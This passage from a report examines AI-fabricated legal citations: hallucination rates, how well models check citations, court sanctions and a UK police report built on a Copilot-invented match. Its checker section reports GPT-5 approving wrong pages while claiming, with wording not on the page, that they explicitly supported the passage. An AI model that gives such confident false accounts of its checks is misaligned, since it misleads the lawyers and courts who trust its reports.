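None of the eight models dates from 2026. More recently, *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai legislation and compared each section they cited with a collection of Thai statutes. The best models almost never cited a section that did not exist, but the open model GLM 5.3 Flash did so in 14.9% of its checked citations, and a version with extra legal training did so in 11.1%. When the models had a search tool, the rate was at or near zero for all 13 proprietary models. Some small open models rarely or never used the tool, and the worst of these still invented 23.8% of the sections it cited.

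A leading 2026 model that searches before it answers therefore probably invents far fewer citations than GPT-5.1 did. But the Thai result cannot be used as the rate for American filings, because a national statute book is much smaller and more orderly than the decisions of all American courts. The test also did not count real sections cited for rules they do not contain.

### From one citation to a whole filing

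One invented case can discredit a filing, so a lawyer needs to know the chance that a draft contains at least one. If a draft has n citations, each with the same probability p of being invented, and the errors are independent, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If errors are independent, a draft with 20 citations has a 74% chance of containing at least one error at GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57% (1 − 0.9343²⁰). At the mid-2024 rate of 1.23%, the chance is 22% for 20 citations and 39% for 40, so a model that cites more cases can lose some of the benefit of a lower error rate.

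Invented citations are probably not independent of one another, because a model may get every citation right in a familiar area of law and invent several on an obscure point. Suppose that all of GPT-5.1's inventions fell in a quarter of its drafts. The average would still be 1.3 per 20 citations, but the rate within those drafts would be about 26%, and almost all of them would contain at least one invention. A random draft would then have about a 25% chance of containing an invented case, rather than the 74% calculated by assuming independence. If inventions do cluster, a checker who finds one should be more suspicious of the other citations in that draft.

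### Error rates of legal research tools

Instead of general chatbots, lawyers can use research tools that search a legal database before answering. *Hallucination‐Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested tools from LexisNexis and from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that Lexis+ AI answered 65% of queries correctly and hallucinated on 17%, while Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% correctly and hallucinated on 33%.

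These figures are shares of answers, not of citations, so they aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.1's 6.57%. LawNext mentions longer answers as one reason for Westlaw's higher rate.

The figures are also out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the researchers last updated their paper in May 2024 and did not test the companies' newer products, Protégé and CoCounsel. Newer tools can still produce errors. According to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*, in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, though one brief is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

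*VLAIR* (2025), published in October by the testing company Vals AI, compared ChatGPT and three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with a group of lawyers on 200 questions of American law. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the AI products gave more accurate answers than the lawyers. The legal products did better than ChatGPT on authoritativeness, another scoring criterion, but sometimes gave no answer because of technical faults or missing sources.

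Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing from the benchmark. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If vendors can withdraw poor results, the published scores will overstate how well the market as a whole performs. The closest recent figure is still from Das and colleagues, who found that 8% to 20% of answers from the best system they tested were faulty.

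### Using a model to check citations

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models could check citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and planted errors of the five types in half of them. They added 300 model-written statements of what a case had decided, 42 of which were correct. The resulting 1,300 excerpts contained 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 were false. They scored the checkers on 390 of the excerpts.

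GPT-5 worked as an agent that could look up citations in CourtListener, open decisions, search their text and search the web. It took 15.3 steps per excerpt on average, with a limit of 30. It found 84.4% of the errors, a figure known as recall, compared with 58.2% when it had no tools. Its F1 score was 55.0%. F1 combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of flags that point to a real error:

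F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Solving for precision gives

P = F1 · R / (2R − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

This agrees with the 40.8% that Liu and colleagues report. It means that about 59 of every 100 flagged passages contain no error, and a judge's clerk has to look up all 100 to find out which. About one error in six gets no flag.

Many false flags come from gaps in CourtListener's free database. Its lookup could not find 132 of the genuine citations in the test, often because they used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of these, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, running on the 2026 model Opus 4.8, flagged only 11%, partly because it searched for the decision when the number returned nothing. Overall, 76% of Claude Code's flags were right, but it found only 63% of the errors. A clerk using it would waste less time on false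 flags than with GPT-5 but would miss more errors.

GPT-5 found all the non-existent cases and mismatched names, 95% of the misquotations, 83% of the misstated holdings and 53% of the wrong pages. The perfect score on non-existent cases probably overstates its ability, because the researchers created those citations with made-up reporter series, which are easier to spot than a fake citation to a plausible page in a real series. Wrong pages were hard to catch partly because a fifth of the decisions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

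While reviewing GPT-5's flags, the researchers also noticed more than ten human errors in the briefs. One lawyer had written "Fuentes v. Shervin" for *Fuentes v. Shevin*, and another had cited volume 624 of a reporter instead of 642. A checker that finds such errors is useful even for a filing written without a model.

### Why flags are less reliable when errors are rare

About a quarter of the citations in Liu and colleagues' excerpts were false, far more than in a careful lawyer's brief. When errors are rarer, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms, as with Schnell's detector of model-written text.

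To work this out for citations, one needs to know how often a checker flags a correct one. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, measured this for 14 model configurations. He supplied each model with a passage and the text of the page it cited. In the hardest version he changed only the page number, so that the citation pointed to another part of the same case. On legal briefs, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning flagged 82% of the wrong pages and 14.4% of the correct citations. If those rates stayed the same, 1,000 citations would produce these flags:

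| Wrong citations among 1,000 | Wrong ones flagged | Correct ones flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 205 | 108 | 65% |
| 50 | 41 | 137 | 23% |
| 10 | 8 | 143 | 5% |

A checker with many false alarms can still save work. If 50 of 1,000 citations are wrong, a clerk could check the 178 that are flagged instead of all 1,000 and find 41 of the errors. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the nine missed errors could do. If only ten citations are wrong, the clerk would check about 18 flags for each error found and might soon stop taking the flags seriously.

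### What checkers find hard

When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models detected the change 93% to 100% of the time. They detected a wrong page in only 37% to 61% of citations from court opinions and 52% to 83% of those from briefs. Every model had the text of the cited page, so missing page numbers cannot explain the lower rates. Some of the misses may not be real errors, because the substituted page occasionally also supports the point.

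Models often accepted a wrong page because it dealt with the same case or topic. In one example, a passage quoted a rule about reading statements in context, but the page supplied was about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 approved the citation and backed its answer with wording that was not on the page. When GPT-5 missed a wrong page, it claimed in about two thirds of its explanations that the page explicitly supported the passage. A lawyer who read only the explanation would be reassured by support that GPT-5 had made up.

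An ordinary text search would have caught many of these misses. When GPT-5 approved a wrong page for a passage containing a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. Verma instructed the models to look for the exact words and reject pages that were merely on the same topic. On briefs, GPT-5.4 with reasoning then caught 89% of wrong pages, up from 82%, but it also flagged 21% of correct citations, up from 14%.

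*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) reports much better results from giving models the full decision and a short claim about it. The test used 3,396 claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court. A quarter of the claims were supported by the decision, half contradicted it, and a quarter gave information that it did not contain. Gemini 3 Flash classified 97% of the claims correctly. It was also used to build the test, which may have raised its score, but two other models reached 95% and 94%.

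Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted 3.5% of unsupported claims and recognised at least 99.5% of supported ones. At those rates, about nine in ten of its flags would be right even if only 5% of the claims in a filing were wrong. So models can check a holding well when given the right decision, and much of the difficulty in Liu and colleagues' test probably came from finding and opening that decision.

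The results still show the weakness that Verma found. Across all seven models, 4.3% of contradicted claims passed as supported, compared with 15.4% of claims with no basis in the decision. Llama 3.3, the weakest model, accepted almost half of these unsupported claims. But Demir and Canbaz applied a strict standard. One claim said an appeal was about leaving the scene of an accident, while the decision gave only the number of the traffic law. Models that could identify the law from its number accepted the description, and many lawyers would too.

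There were 290 claims that at least three of the seven models got wrong, but only eight that all seven got wrong, so a second model can catch some of the first one's errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this on a related task, in which models had to identify the holding for which a court had cited a case, and the right answer was sometimes missing from the options. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong holding for 18.4% of items. Accepting its choice only when a cheaper model agreed reduced this to 9.4%. But the share of items a person would have to review unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%, and the cost of running the models rose by about 1%.

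### A checking procedure and its costs

The easiest checks should come first, because a reviewer doesn't need to read a cited case once it is found not to exist. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) points readers to Free Law Project's free tools for this purpose. The table lists the checks in an order based on the evidence above.

| Step | Errors it can find | What the checker needs | Main cost |
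|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the citation and compare the name | Non-existent case, mismatched name | CourtListener, then other sources if it has no match | Free for most cases |
| Search the decision for each quotation | Misquotation | Full text of the decision | Free where the text is online |
| Open the cited page | Wrong page | A copy with original page numbers | Often a paid database |
| Read the relevant part of the decision | Misstated holding | Full text and some legal knowledge | Mostly the reader's time |
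| Check later decisions and whether the rule fits the facts | Outdated or inapplicable law | A citator, which lists later decisions citing the case | Usually a paid database, plus time |

A failed lookup does not prove that a case is invented. Liu and colleagues collected 27,949 distinct citations from briefs written before ChatGPT, and CourtListener could not find about 10% of them. When a lookup fails, the checker can search the web for the case name and docket number (the number the court gave the case). A mention in a court document from before ChatGPT is good evidence that the case exists. A recent mention is weaker evidence, because courts now name invented cases when they discipline people for citing them.

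If free sources fail, the checker may have to pay. PACER, the official system for federal court records, charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues report that commercial databases routinely bill up to $100 per query. Those databases also supply many of the missing page numbers and the main citators, which show whether a decision is still good law. CourtListener does not show this.

A model is most useful for the fourth step, once the checker has given it the decision. It can point to claims that look unsupported, but the checker should read the passage rather than rely on the model's explanation. The models in Demir's experiment cost between about 1 cent and 66 cents per 1,000 questions. Those questions used short excerpts, so full decisions would cost more, but the checker's time would still be the larger expense.

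To check citations, a law firm with a Westlaw or Lexis subscription mainly needs staff time. A self-represented litigant can do the first two steps for free in most cases, but may have no practical way to confirm a page number or find out whether a later court has overruled the decision. Canada has reduced part of this problem with CanLII, a free database that covers all Canadian courts and is generally complete for decisions after 2001. One Canadian tribunal said that checking whether a cited case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

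## Fabricated citations in court filings and how courts respond

A lawyer who signs a draft without checking it may put invented cases before a judge. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. In 2023, the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to help oppose the airline's motion to dismiss, because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database run by the French lawyer and scholar Damien Charlotin, records that their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist.

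When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them. They submitted copies of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also written and which cited more invented cases. On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He imposed the penalty mainly for their conduct after the challenge, when they could have withdrawn the citations and apologised.

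Charlotin lists two similar cases slightly earlier than *Mata*, a Brazilian electoral case from April 2023 and an Australian criminal appeal from May. But *Mata* became the standard warning. The UNC Law Library reports that, by LexisNexis's count, other courts had cited it 289 times by June 2026. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in 2023 that the story would spread widely and, he hoped, "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

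### What the database counts

Charlotin's database listed 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal-data company that downloaded and analysed the entries. By 23 November the total was 2,334, as Robert reported in the ABA Journal article *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

Each entry in Charlotin's database is a decision in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on material invented by a model. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin includes some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. Some decisions impose a heavy fine, while others contain only a one-sentence warning. The total of 2,334 is therefore a count of decisions, not of sanctions or lawyers.

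The number of faulty filings is unknown, because a filing reaches the database only after several things have happened. If F is the number of filings and h is the share with hallucinated material, the expected number of entries is roughly

entries ≈ F · h · n · w · r

where n is the chance that someone notices the problem, w the chance that the court then writes about it, and r the chance that Charlotin finds the decision. Only the number of entries is known. The November total would fit 10,000 faulty filings of which nearly a quarter reached the database, or 100,000 of which about one in 43 did. It gives no error rate per filing either, since nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with a model.

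Counts of the decisions differ. In early June 2026 Charlotin had listed 1,058 American cases, while LexisNexis had put its warning on 889 and Westlaw on 797, according to the UNC Law Library. Coverage outside the United States is thinner because court records there are often harder to search. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate British list, which includes suspected and disputed cases and reached 100 entries in October 2026 (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026.

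### Who files them

Most of the American entries involve self-represented litigants. Vaquill counted 885 such entries in October 2026, against 587 involving lawyers. In Lee's list, 64% of entries concern people or companies without a lawyer and 18% concern lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors, and neither do the American figures. Self-represented litigants may use models more, or judges may read their citations more sceptically.

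In the most detailed study of the lawyers, *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford looked up the lawyers' firms in 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, covering June 2023 to early October 2025. The cases involved 129 firms or public offices. Half of these (65) were lawyers practising alone, and 51 were firms of two to 25 lawyers. Only 11 firms were larger, but two of them, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, have more than 1,000 lawyers each. The faulty filing came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and from the defendant's in 31%.

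About 90% of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were small. This does not prove that small firms are more careless, because most American law firms are small and Pfefferkorn did not compare the sample with the firms behind court filings in general. Small firms might still be more careless, since a lawyer working alone has no colleague to check a brief and may not be able to afford the databases that make checking easy.

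Only 34 of the 114 cases named the tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's tools in six and Anthropic's Claude in five. Vaquill's later count is similar, with ChatGPT in about half of the 117 lawyer entries that name a tool and products sold to lawyers in roughly 30 to 40. ChatGPT has far more users than most of these products, so its lead is weak evidence of how risky it is. Banning only ChatGPT would not have prevented many of these errors.

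Pfefferkorn found no prosecutors among the filers of fabricated citations, and only two public offices, a public defender and a county's lawyers. Prosecutors have since filed them too. In January 2026 a California court ordered a prosecutor to explain a filing that contained an invented case and misstated the law, according to Charlotin's entry for *Kjoller v. California*. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited a non-existent case to the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report, which said the newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Someone who takes a case from such an answer may not think of it as using AI.

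Lawyers for public bodies can also submit fabricated material to courts. *A legal filing by the Houston Housing Authority is full of fake quotations* (Marks, 2025) describes a brief with 11 invented quotations attributed to real cases. The law firm that wrote the brief would not say whether it had used AI.

Some of the invented material is evidence rather than law. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal. In an English assault case, Bot Mutiny reports, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the victim's mother and asked for a statement that would achieve the highest sentence and make the judge weep. The Court of Appeal upheld the four-year sentence but said that no officer should ever prepare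 a witness statement this way.

### What a signature already promises

American courts could already punish fabricated citations under existing rules. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to anyone who signs a paper in a federal civil case, including a self-represented litigant. By filing the paper, the signer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry under the circumstances, that the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it, and that the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. An invented case is not existing law, and a signer who never looked it up will struggle to show that they made a reasonable inquiry.

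Rule 11 also limits sanctions to what is enough to deter the signer and others from similar conduct. A party who asks for sanctions must first give the other side 21 days to withdraw the filing. This period does not apply when a judge raises the problem without such a request, but in New York's federal courts the judge then generally has to find bad faith. This is one reason the lawyers' behaviour after the challenge mattered so much in *Mata*.

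Lawyers also have a duty of candour, or honesty towards the court. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow closely, forbid a lawyer from *knowingly* making a false statement of law to a court or leaving one uncorrected. A lawyer who trusts ChatGPT and cites an invented case has not knowingly made a false statement, but breaches the duty by failing to correct it after learning that the case is invented.

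In England, the leading judgment is *Ayinde v Haringey*, in which the High Court dealt with two cases together in June 2025. In the first, a barrister cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's claim against a London council. In the second, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI. The judges held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before relying on it, even when someone else did the research.

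The judges in *Ayinde* said they could publicly reprimand a lawyer, make costs orders, strike out a case, refer the lawyer to a professional regulator, start contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, refer the lawyer to the police. They found the barrister's conduct serious enough for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them, partly because she was very junior. They referred the lawyers to their regulators instead. They also said that guidance alone had not worked, and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make sure their lawyers comply.

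### From a warning to the end of the case

American courts use a similar range of responses, most often the mild ones. Among 50 decisions in Charlotin's database dated 9 to 23 January 2026, almost all of them American, 16 of the 28 self-represented litigants received only a warning, compared with four of the 21 lawyers. Some of the remaining decisions list no outcome, and in others the court had only ordered the signer to explain, so a penalty may have followed.

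Of the 587 American lawyer entries that Vaquill counted, 158 list a dollar amount, with a median of $3,000. These amounts include both fines and orders to pay the other side's legal fees. Some of the 158 are also among the 116 entries that record a professional sanction, such as referral to the body that licenses lawyers. Some judges make lawyers tell others about the mistake. In *Hodges v. Meridian Waste*, a Florida federal court ordered $7,000 in costs and required the lawyer to speak to bar associations or law students about the experience.

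The most severe sanction is losing the case. A federal judge in New York imposed case-terminating sanctions over a lawyer's false citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Losing the case also punishes the client, who probably didn't know how the lawyer did the research.

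Five decisions from 2025 and 2026 suggest what moves a court up or down this range. Details of the Texas hearing come from Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney's AI Mistakes* (2025), those of *Gharavi* from Charlotin, and the rest from Vaquill's reading of the orders.

| Decision | What went wrong | Response | What the court stressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gharavi v. Google*, California, January 2026 | One non-existent case, taken from Bloomberg Law's research service | No sanction | An inadvertent error, neither reckless nor in bad faith |
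| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | Hallucinated material from a tool the court could not identify | $2,500 | The lawyer was not forthcoming |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | Errors from AI, which the lawyers did not disclose when they corrected them | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court | No disclosure and no apology |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026 | Fake cases, later deleted while the claims they supported stayed in | $110,204 | A cover-up |
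| Hearing in Travis County, Texas, September 2025 | At least six real cases that said something different | Motion dismissed, fine likely | The lawyer's signature and oath |

How the lawyer responded after the error was found explains much of the difference in sanctions. In *Fletcher* the judges wrote that they would probably have imposed a lesser sanction had the lawyer "accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming". The Ninth Circuit made a similar remark in *Lnu*. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the state bar. Law360 reported the case under the headline *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken the conduct rules but fined only two of them $3,000. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility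 for it, as Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports.

Candour does not fully explain the differences in how courts respond. The lawyer in *Gharavi* had copied the citation from an established research service, which was more reasonable than relying on a chatbot. The size of a payment also often depends on how much work the errors caused the other side, so a candid lawyer who cited 40 invented cases could owe more than an evasive lawyer who cited two.

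Other lawyers should probably worry most about the Texas hearing. The cases in that motion were real, so a lookup would have found all of them, but the judge still dismissed the motion. When the lawyer blamed AI, she told him that she was basing the sanctions on his signature. Some courts are less strict about this kind of error. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a case in which a creditor's lawyer used false quotations and attributed rules to the wrong cases. The majority of the appeal judges only reminded the lawyer to take care. Judge Hamilton dissented, arguing that the errors had made the court's work harder and deserved the same sanctions as hallucinated citations. The dissent had the better argument about the burden on the court, since misdescribed cases take more work to catch than invented ones.

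### Rules on certifying citations

Several states have decided that the general duties are not specific enough. The Supreme Court of Florida amended the state's rule on signatures in *In re* (2026), an order of 28 May. Since 15 June, anyone who signs a court filing in Florida represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule covers self-represented litigants as well as lawyers. After notice and a hearing, a court can respond to a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

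The Florida rule has long required good grounds for a document "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". Its new clause on citations has no such qualification, so an honest mistake like the one in *Gharavi* would seem to breach it, although the court could still choose not to punish it. It is less clear whether "accurately cited" covers a real case with a misstated holding.

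Under a draft proposal from Texas Courts, the signer of a filing would represent that they had verified its accuracy, including that its citations, quotations and holdings "are not fabricated". That would cover a holding that a model made up for a real case, but a lawyer who had read the case and misunderstood it could argue that the holding was not fabricated.

The first version of California's proposal would have added a comment to the candour rule in its conduct rules for lawyers, telling them to make sure no authority they cite is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context", according to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). This would extend the duty of candour to careless falsehoods as well as knowing ones. Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) reports that the state bar's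 ethics committee revised the package on 12 June 2026 and sent it out for more comment. The revised text also tells lawyers to verify authorities they cite to clients and other parties. Comments to California's conduct rules guide how the rules are interpreted but cannot by themselves be a basis for discipline, so the proposal would have a weaker effect than Florida's rule.

The main objection to such rules is that they repeat what signers already promise. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi once considered requiring a certificate that a person had checked any AI-generated text. An article in the Texas Lawbook called the certificate largely redundant and warned that it would cause side disputes of its own. The court did not adopt it. Florida's rule avoids part of this problem because it applies to every citation, so nobody has to argue about whether the signer used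 AI. It also replaced differing local orders on disclosing AI use.

For lawyers, the new wording adds little beyond a reminder. It may help self-represented litigants more, since few of them know what Rule 11 means by a reasonable inquiry, and "exist" is easy to understand. Shay Elbaum's more practical proposal, summarised in Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026), would require anyone who cites an unpublished case to attach a copy. They would have to find the case to attach an authentic copy, but a model can also write a fake one, as happened in *Mata*.

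### Whether sanctions deter

The yearly figures give little sign that sanctions deter lawyers. Vaquill counted four American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October, by which time every lawyer had had three years to hear about *Mata*. But lawyers' use of AI also grew over this period, and judges and opponents learned what to look for. The numbers might have been even higher without sanctions.

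A simple calculation shows where sanctions are likely to work. A lawyer who thinks only about money will check a draft's citations if

c < p · q · S

where c is the cost of checking, p the chance that the draft contains an invented case, q the chance that a court notices and imposes a penalty, and S the size of the penalty. Take a draft with a 22% chance of containing an invented case, which is the figure for 20 citations at the lowest error rate that Liu and colleagues measured. If q is one half and S is the median $3,000, the expected penalty is $330. Checking 20 citations for five minutes each, at $250 an hour, costs about $417. The values for q, the checking time and the hourly rate are guesses, but they show that an ordinary fine may not pay for the check. A suspension or the loss of a major client easily would.

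The more serious difficulty is that p is the lawyer's own estimate. Pfefferkorn found that in many cases the lawyer had not understood that the tool could be wrong. If a lawyer puts p at nearly zero, even a very large S has little effect. Sanctions help here mainly because other lawyers learn from the publicity that p is higher than they thought.

If the threat of discipline had a strong effect, lawyers, who can lose their licences, would probably improve faster than self-represented litigants. There is little sign of this in the database. Lawyers accounted for about 42% of the American entries from the two groups in October 2025 and about 39% of those added over the following year. This comparison is rough because the two groups may have taken up AI at different speeds.

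More recently the number of cases has started to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a drop of about 19%. Robert's fourth-quarter count is 117 so far, but it will probably rise because Charlotin often finds decisions weeks after courts issue them. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, more than it then listed for the whole fourth quarter.

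Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts overall. His explanation is plausible because the best recent models rarely invent a source when they can search for it. Sanctions may also have contributed, and some judges may have stopped writing about a problem that no longer surprises them. The quarterly totals don't show how much each of these factors contributed. Oliver Roberts has proposed that federal courts report all AI-related sanctions to their central administrative office, so the data would at least no longer depend on one researcher's searches.

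A fall in invented cases could also hide a rise in subtler errors. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Demir reports that in October, 933 of the 2,203 matters in the database (42%) included a real authority cited for something it does not support. These errors take longer to find, so n in the first formula is presumably lower for them, and the database will miss more of them.

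### The cost to courts and the help to litigants

When a filing cites an invented case, the other side's lawyers have to search for it and bill their client for the time, and court staff repeat the search before the judge holds a hearing or writes an order. Judges have also begun to criticise lawyers who fail to notice their opponents' fake citations, according to an ABA Journal article that Currier (2026) reposted. As a result, people who may never have used a model have to check for its mistakes.

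Without a chatbot, people who cannot afford a lawyer often fill in a form alone or make no claim at all. A model can explain what a motion to dismiss is, put events in order and turn an angry letter into something a judge can follow. Charlotin's database records the cases where this went wrong, but nobody keeps a comparable list of litigants who filed a clearer claim or met a deadline because of a model. These figures therefore cannot show whether models help self-represented litigants on balance.

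Fabricated citations can seriously harm a litigant. *Peters v. Banner Health*, a case from January 2026, resulted in a recommendation to dismiss a self-represented litigant's case with prejudice, which would prevent her from bringing it again. The judges in *Suday v. Suday*, a Texas appeal decided the same week, were more lenient. They could find almost none of the cases cited in one of the appellant's briefs, but they decided the appeal on its merits and added a warning about AI tools.

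The Texas approach seems right for a first mistake by someone without a lawyer. A fake citation gives a court no reason to accept an argument, but the person's underlying claim may still be true, and ignoring the citation usually removes most of the harm. A penalty is much easier to justify after a warning, because the litigant can no longer claim not to have known. Lawyers have less excuse for a first mistake, since clients pay them to know whether a case exists.

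## Government reports and audits drafted with models

A government report usually has no opposing lawyer to check its sources before a committee or minister acts on it. In 2025, a police force in England and a consultancy in Australia both gave public bodies reports containing invented material that their own reviewers had missed.

### A match that never took place

In November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. The city council takes advice on such events from a safety advisory group, whose members include the police and local councillors. On 16 October the group followed the preference of West Midlands Police and advised Aston Villa not to give the visiting fans any tickets.

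The prime minister publicly called this the wrong decision, and the group met again on 24 October to reconsider it. Its chair asked the police for a written report that would be "robust and capable of carrying the weight" placed on it. The silver commander, the officer planning the operation, wrote the report, and the top level of the force approved it. The report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. No such match took place, and West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that evening.

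In a letter to the home secretary, the chief inspector of constabulary, whose office inspects police forces, traced the false fixture to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web (Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*). A member of the force told the inspectors that the sentence resulted from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". Some of the report's material had never passed through the force's intelligence staff, and the officer responsible for intelligence on the operation did not help prepare it.

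### What the police told Parliament

The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) describes how long it took MPs to get a correct explanation. On 1 December 2025 the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the committee that the fixture came from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used AI. On 6 January he said the force did not use AI at all. He said an officer had searched football intelligence systems, found nothing and then "basically Googled" for earlier matches, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

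Guildford corrected this in a letter of 12 January, two days before the date of the inspectorate's letter. He wrote that he had learned about Copilot while the force was preparing its response to the inspectors, and that he had believed what he told MPs. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not misled it on purpose. Some people in the force knew about the unauthorised AI search by 6 January but had not told him. The committee still criticised him for a "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", because MPs had asked him directly about AI five weeks earlier.

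The inspectors learned where the sentence came from by interviewing staff. A more important source was an online meeting on 1 October, in which West Midlands and Dutch police discussed violence around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024. Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch officers had said, because nobody recorded the meeting and the officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he told MPs that he had sent the email eight days after the meeting. Poor record-keeping therefore hindered the inspectors' efforts to reconstruct the evidence at least as much as Copilot did.

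### Copilot's errors and the force's own bias

The West Ham fixture was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed in the report of 24 October. The other seven concerned Amsterdam.

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | No such match took place |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200, and said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
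| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli armed forces | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, with no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| Those fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentioned one assault on one driver |
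| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan went into a canal, apparently thrown by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the Amsterdam claims also began with a Copilot query, but did not specify which. Others came from people. Guildford admitted that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption", and the Dutch commanders' remark about Paris suggests that someone may have misheard or misremembered it.

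The West Ham sentence was the easiest of these errors to disprove, and probably the least important, since it mentioned a fixture but alleged no disorder. The claim about the river was much more serious because it described a Maccabi fan who was a victim as an attacker. Checking it against the official Dutch reports, which the force had already assessed, would have shown it was false.

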